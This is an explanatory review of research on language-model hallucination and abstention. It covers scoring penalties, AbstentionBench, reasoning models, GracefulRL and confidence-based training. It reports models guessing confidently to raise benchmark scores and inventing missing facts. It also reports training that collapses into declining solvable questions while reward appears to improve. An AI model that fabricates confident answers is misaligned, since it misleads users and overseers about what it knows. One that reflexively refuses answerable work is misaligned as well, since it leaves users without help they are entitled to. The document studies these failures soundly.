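Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why hallucinations (confident falsehoods) persist despite developers' efforts to remove them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that reply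 below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. One abstains on the remaining 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses on all 400 and on average scores 64%, with 360 wrong answers. A developer who compared only accuracy would release the second model.

Models start guessing in pretraining, before anyone grades their answers. In this first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their clearest example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample roughly equals the chance that the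 next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Where a birthday is expected, the training text usually gives a date, so the model does too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of such a model satisfies

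$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $W$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, $N$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration. With $s = 0.2$, $W = 364$, ten million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 15%. It can fall below this only if $\delta$ is large, as it would be for a model that always replied "I don't know".

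The bound applies to the model that pretraining produces. Later training can in principle remove all these errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading for their persistence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of existing benchmarks. Each question would state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" zero, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then earns more than abstaining if

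$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > t$$

This is Chow's rule expressed in exam points. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 at 90%. With a penalty of 9, the model that abstains when unsure still scores 600 points in the example above, but the one that always guesses scores 640 − 3,240 = −2,600.

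Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The new part of the proposal is to print the threshold in the question, and to do so in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. When the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best at low penalties, and one that abstains more often scores best at high penalties. Printing it allows a single model to adjust how often it abstains and score best at every penalty. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, calls this behavioural calibration in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

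One objection is that the thresholds would be arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies by user. But they argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows fair grading if everyone can see it.

A more serious problem is that test scores are only one influence on a model. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes them from the rewards used in training and the choices a company makes about its product. New scoring directly changes which models look best, but it changes training only where developers also train on the benchmark. Ravikumar therefore considers the reform necessary but not sufficient. He cites an index by Jackson and colleagues that sets the penalty at 1. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it. Developers have also made some progress under the old scoring. According to OpenAI's *Why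 language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

The proposal also doesn't change the benchmark questions. If every question in a benchmark is answerable, a model can get full marks at every threshold without having to detect when a question lacks information needed to answer it.

### Questions that lack a premise

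A vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a language model how much to give the dog. The model should ask what the dog weighs. If it assumed 20 kilograms, it would answer 100 mg, four times the prescribed dose for a 5-kilogram dog.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A question may be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, it assumes something false, the answer has changed since the model's training, it is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intention is unclear. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. For example, "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The datasets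 also contain answerable questions, to detect when a model abstains but should have answered.

Results varied widely between datasets. Models declined to answer nearly all the questions in a dataset of questions with no known answers, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in a dataset of medical consultations. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. Models were usually right when they declined, so false abstentions were not the main problem.

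To find out how training affects abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on human preferences made the model abstain more often in most situations. But when the context lacked a fact needed for the answer, training on example replies sharply reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that the examples included few such questions, just as vision-language models seem to lack training on questions about missing images. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, also reduced abstention.

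### What reasoning training changes

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on the maths and science questions, the subjects in which they had received most training. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented one and solved the completed problem.

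Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems. On unanswerable problems, it made the model abstain less often in one maths set and did not improve abstention in another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The researchers suggest that training with rewards for checkable answers favours definite replies, because every problem in that training has a definite answer.

The evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and the newest models in the test date from early 2025. The automatic judge also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. But other work supports the same conclusion. Ravikumar describes a 2026 study in which Yin and colleagues found that reasoning training made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, even when the models trained only on school maths problems, without tools.

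OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 doesn't contradict these findings. Reasoning can reduce false statements by helping a model work out more answers, but the same model may still make up a dog's weight when a question leaves it out.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that both kinds of model abstained more, with little loss of precision, when instructions added to the prompt described the situations in which a model should not answer. They doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but developers can use such a prompt immediately.

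### Doubt that does not reach the answer

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. When the judge also read these steps, it found more signs of abstention, but it also found more of them on answerable questions, particularly with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Searching the reasoning for expressions of doubt would therefore produce many false alarms.

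*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to explicitly abstain. Similarly, researchers found that several models could identify invalid images when asked but otherwise did not mention them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a possible mechanism for abstaining on questions about people. A pathway inside a Claude model leads to "cannot answer" by default, and recognition of a familiar name can switch it off. If the name is familiar but the model never learned the fact in question, the default refusal could be switched off even though the model has no answer. This mechanism wouldn't help with the prednisone question, in which everything is familiar and only a number is missing.

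### Rewarding a fallback

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, add a third outcome. A success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a fallback such as "I don't know" earns $c$, a number between 0 and 1. If $p_S$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of success and fallback, the expected reward is

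$$J = p_S + c\,p_F$$

An attempt is worth more than the fallback if its chance of success is above $c$. The obvious method is to maximise $J$ by policy gradient, which adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Arora and colleagues found that this often fails.

An experiment with a small network that moved through mazes demonstrated the problem. The network could look for the goal, which it had to reach within 50 steps, or walk to a safe square that was always easy to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. Every maze had a solution, and at the start the network found it roughly a fifth of the time. When the reward for reaching the safe square was 0.1, the network stopped going there. When the reward was 0.3 or more, the network soon went there every time without looking for the goal.

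At that point the safe square was the better choice, because its reward of 0.3 was higher than the expected reward for an attempt. But the network could have become much better with practice, and once it stopped making attempts, it had nothing to learn from.

### Why the usual gradient fades

A model with just three possible outputs shows the effect exactly. Let a softmax turn the scores $z_S$, $z_F$ and $z_E$ into the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The push that policy gradient gives to the success score is

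$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_S} = p_S\,(1 - J)$$

As successes become rare, the push towards them disappears. Arora and colleagues therefore replace the objective with the sum of two logarithms:

$$J_{\log} = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1 - p_E)$$

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards anything that isn't an error. The push on the success score becomes

$$\frac{\partial J_{\log}}{\partial z_S} = (1-c)(1-p_S) + c\,\frac{p_S\,p_E}{1-p_E}$$

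which approaches $1-c$ as successes become rare. The table compares the two with $c = 0.4$.

| Fallback | Success | Error | Push from expected reward | Push from the two logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00006 | 0.60 |

When the model falls back 98% of the time, the new objective pushes it towards success about 100 times harder.

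These are averages over all possible attempts, but real training uses only a sample. With a success rate of 1% and 32 attempts per problem, the sample contains at least one success only about 27% of the time. The new method, GracefulRL, gives great weight to rare successes, but it can learn only from those in the sample. In the maze with $c = 0.8$, GracefulRL itself collapsed into always falling back with 16 or 32 attempts, but kept some successes with 64.

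The stronger push also has a price. Suppose the model solves a certain problem with probability $q$ whenever it tries, and training can change only how often it tries. To maximise expected reward, it should never try if $q$ is below $c$. The sum of logarithms is highest if it tries a share

$$a = \frac{1-c}{1-q}$$

of the time. With $q = 0.1$ and $c = 0.8$, that is 22%. So the objective makes the model keep practising on hard problems, but it also makes it keep guessing on some that it should decline.

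### Results on maths and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on maths problems. Each model learned five levels of caution at once. They paired $c = 0$ with an instruction to always attempt an answer, and $c = 0.8$ with an instruction to be careful and avoid guessing.

On AIME, a difficult American school competition, the larger model's most cautious setting reduced its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the avoided errors were therefore on problems the model would not have solved anyway.

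These figures also show that the model answered too often at $c = 0.8$. A fallback reward of 0.8 should make it answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. With 79.1% errors, its success rate at $c = 0$ was at most 20.9%, so at $c = 0.8$ it was at most 17.8%. At that setting it answered about 27% of the problems and got at least a third of those wrong, so $c$ doesn't guarantee a level of accuracy. Declining every AIME problem would have earned an average reward of 0.80, while the model earned at most 0.76.

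Ordinary policy gradient did much worse than GracefulRL on the smaller model. With $c = 0.4$, it ended up declining every training problem, while GracefulRL solved 21% and declined 58%. The researchers also tried tying the fallback reward to the model's current success rate, but the models eventually almost never fell back.

In Minesweeper, a 4-billion-parameter model reveals squares and loses if it hits a mine. If it reaches the turn limit without hitting one, the game counts as a fallback. When trained without a fallback reward, the model succeeded in 67.4% of games and made errors in 17.0%. With a fallback reward of $c = 0.5$, successes rose to 77.4% and errors fell to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions from which it could still win. Without the fallback reward, the model made more errors late in the game, when a safe move that didn't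 finish the board earned nothing.

All these models are tiny by current commercial standards, and the researchers did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

### Penalties that silence a model

Several research groups have taken the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests and used it as a training reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$, and abstaining scores 0.

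Suppose $\lambda = 4$, so that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when confidence is above 80%. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If it answers every question, its average reward is 0.75 on the easy ones and −2.5 on the hard ones, or −0.875 overall. If the model mostly has one general tendency to answer, training lowers it for both kinds, and the model stops answering questions it can solve. The average reward still rises from −0.875 towards zero, which can look like progress to the developer.

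Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. One would expect this to stop the collapse. But if the model answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ and $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$, the pull back towards the original is proportional to

$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,(v_0 - v)$$

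A model that answers 88% of questions starts at about $v_0 = 2$. The formula gives a pull of 0.5 when $v$ has fallen to 0, but only 0.008 at $v = -7$, where the model answers fewer than one question in 1,000. The pull is weakest where it is most needed because the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ shrinks much faster than the distance from $v_0$ grows. The same factor multiplies the push from the reward.

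GRPO, a popular training method, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. It generates a group of replies to each question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. If only one of eight replies attempts an answer, its adjusted reward is $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The model then learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, even if the designer set the penalty to require 90%.

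Che and colleagues recommend that the model always give an answer together with a stated confidence $r$. Training rewards correct answers and adds the score $1 - (Y - r)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score is highest on average when $r$ equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies a confidence threshold for abstaining only after training. Because the model can't abstain during training, it can't learn to abstain on every question.

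Their theory does not cover an ordinary transformer, which uses the same weights to answer and to refuse, but they also ran experiments. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. When the model was instead trained on stated confidence, its coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved. The only test on a larger model was one run with 7 billion parameters.

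Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with a very similar method, which also trains stated confidence and applies a threshold afterwards. GracefulRL had more successes at every error rate they tested. On AIME, the larger model trained to state its confidence became less accurate as its confidence scores improved. The smaller one used only three confidence values, all 0.2 or lower, which made it a weak baseline.

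The two groups agree about why ordinary training collapses, but their experiments don't show which remedy is better. Stated confidence would let a hospital change the threshold without retraining the model. However, it is harder to apply to a task like Minesweeper, where a model takes many actions and one confidence score at the end would come too late.

### Quitting partway through

A model can also abstain partway through its reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small probe on its internal activity to estimate, after each fragment of text, the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops if the estimate falls below the value of the fallback. If the fallback were worth 0.3, for example, the system would stop at an estimate of 0.2.

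Waiting until the reasoning has begun helps because it's often unclear from the question alone which approach the model will take or where it will go wrong. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system abandoned 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. However, abandoning that many problems would also reduce the number of right answers per 1,000 problems from 160 to 64.

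### Hard questions and unsupported ones

A competition problem contains all the information needed to solve it, even if a particular model can't. The prednisone question is simple arithmetic, but a number is missing. A model might learn to decline competition problems and still answer the prednisone question, because the arithmetic looks easy.

Ravikumar separates four things that people call abstention: a formal "I don't know" function from a theorem about systems that reason consistently, declining because confidence is low, refusing because a policy forbids the answer, and giving a partial answer. These categories keep safety refusals from counting as honesty about uncertainty, but they don't separate low confidence caused by a hard problem from low confidence caused by a missing fact. On the prednisone question, a model could also be very confident in its arithmetic without detecting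 that it had made up the weight.

Most of the training and tests described here used hard problems. The maths problems used to train GracefulRL have checkable answers, and the probe in *Knowing When to Quit* was tested on similar ones. Even the Minesweeper boards were chosen to be solvable by logic, without guessing. The reasons that Arora and colleagues' model wrote before declining also concerned difficulty, such as the complexity of the problem, the time it had spent, or a technique it couldn't recall. In one case it declined because its algebra had led to a contradiction, which might also happen with a faulty question.

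Arora and colleagues tested whether the caution transferred. They gave the larger model 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. The score rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$. An ordinary instruction-trained Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590.

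The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a rising F1 score could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. A program that declined every question would be right to do so 44.7% of the time and would catch every unanswerable question, for an F1 score of about 0.62 over the whole set. That is better than the ordinary model and not far below the most cautious setting, though the comparison is approximate because the paper averages its scores. The researchers also point out that on AbstentionBench, declining an answerable question that is too hard for the model counts as a mistake, even though they trained their model to do this.

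A better test would present each problem in an easy and a hard version, each with and without an essential fact, and report the four abstention rates separately. A model that had learned to detect missing facts would abstain far more often when the fact was removed, even from the easy version. If the model had learned only to avoid difficulty, it would abstain on the hard version but still answer the easy one with the fact missing.

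Developers could also include unanswerable problems in GracefulRL's training without changing the method. Any attempt at such a problem would fail, so only declining would earn a reward. The problems would probably need to cover many kinds of missing evidence, since the vision-language model that learned to decline one kind of unsupported question usually still answered other kinds.
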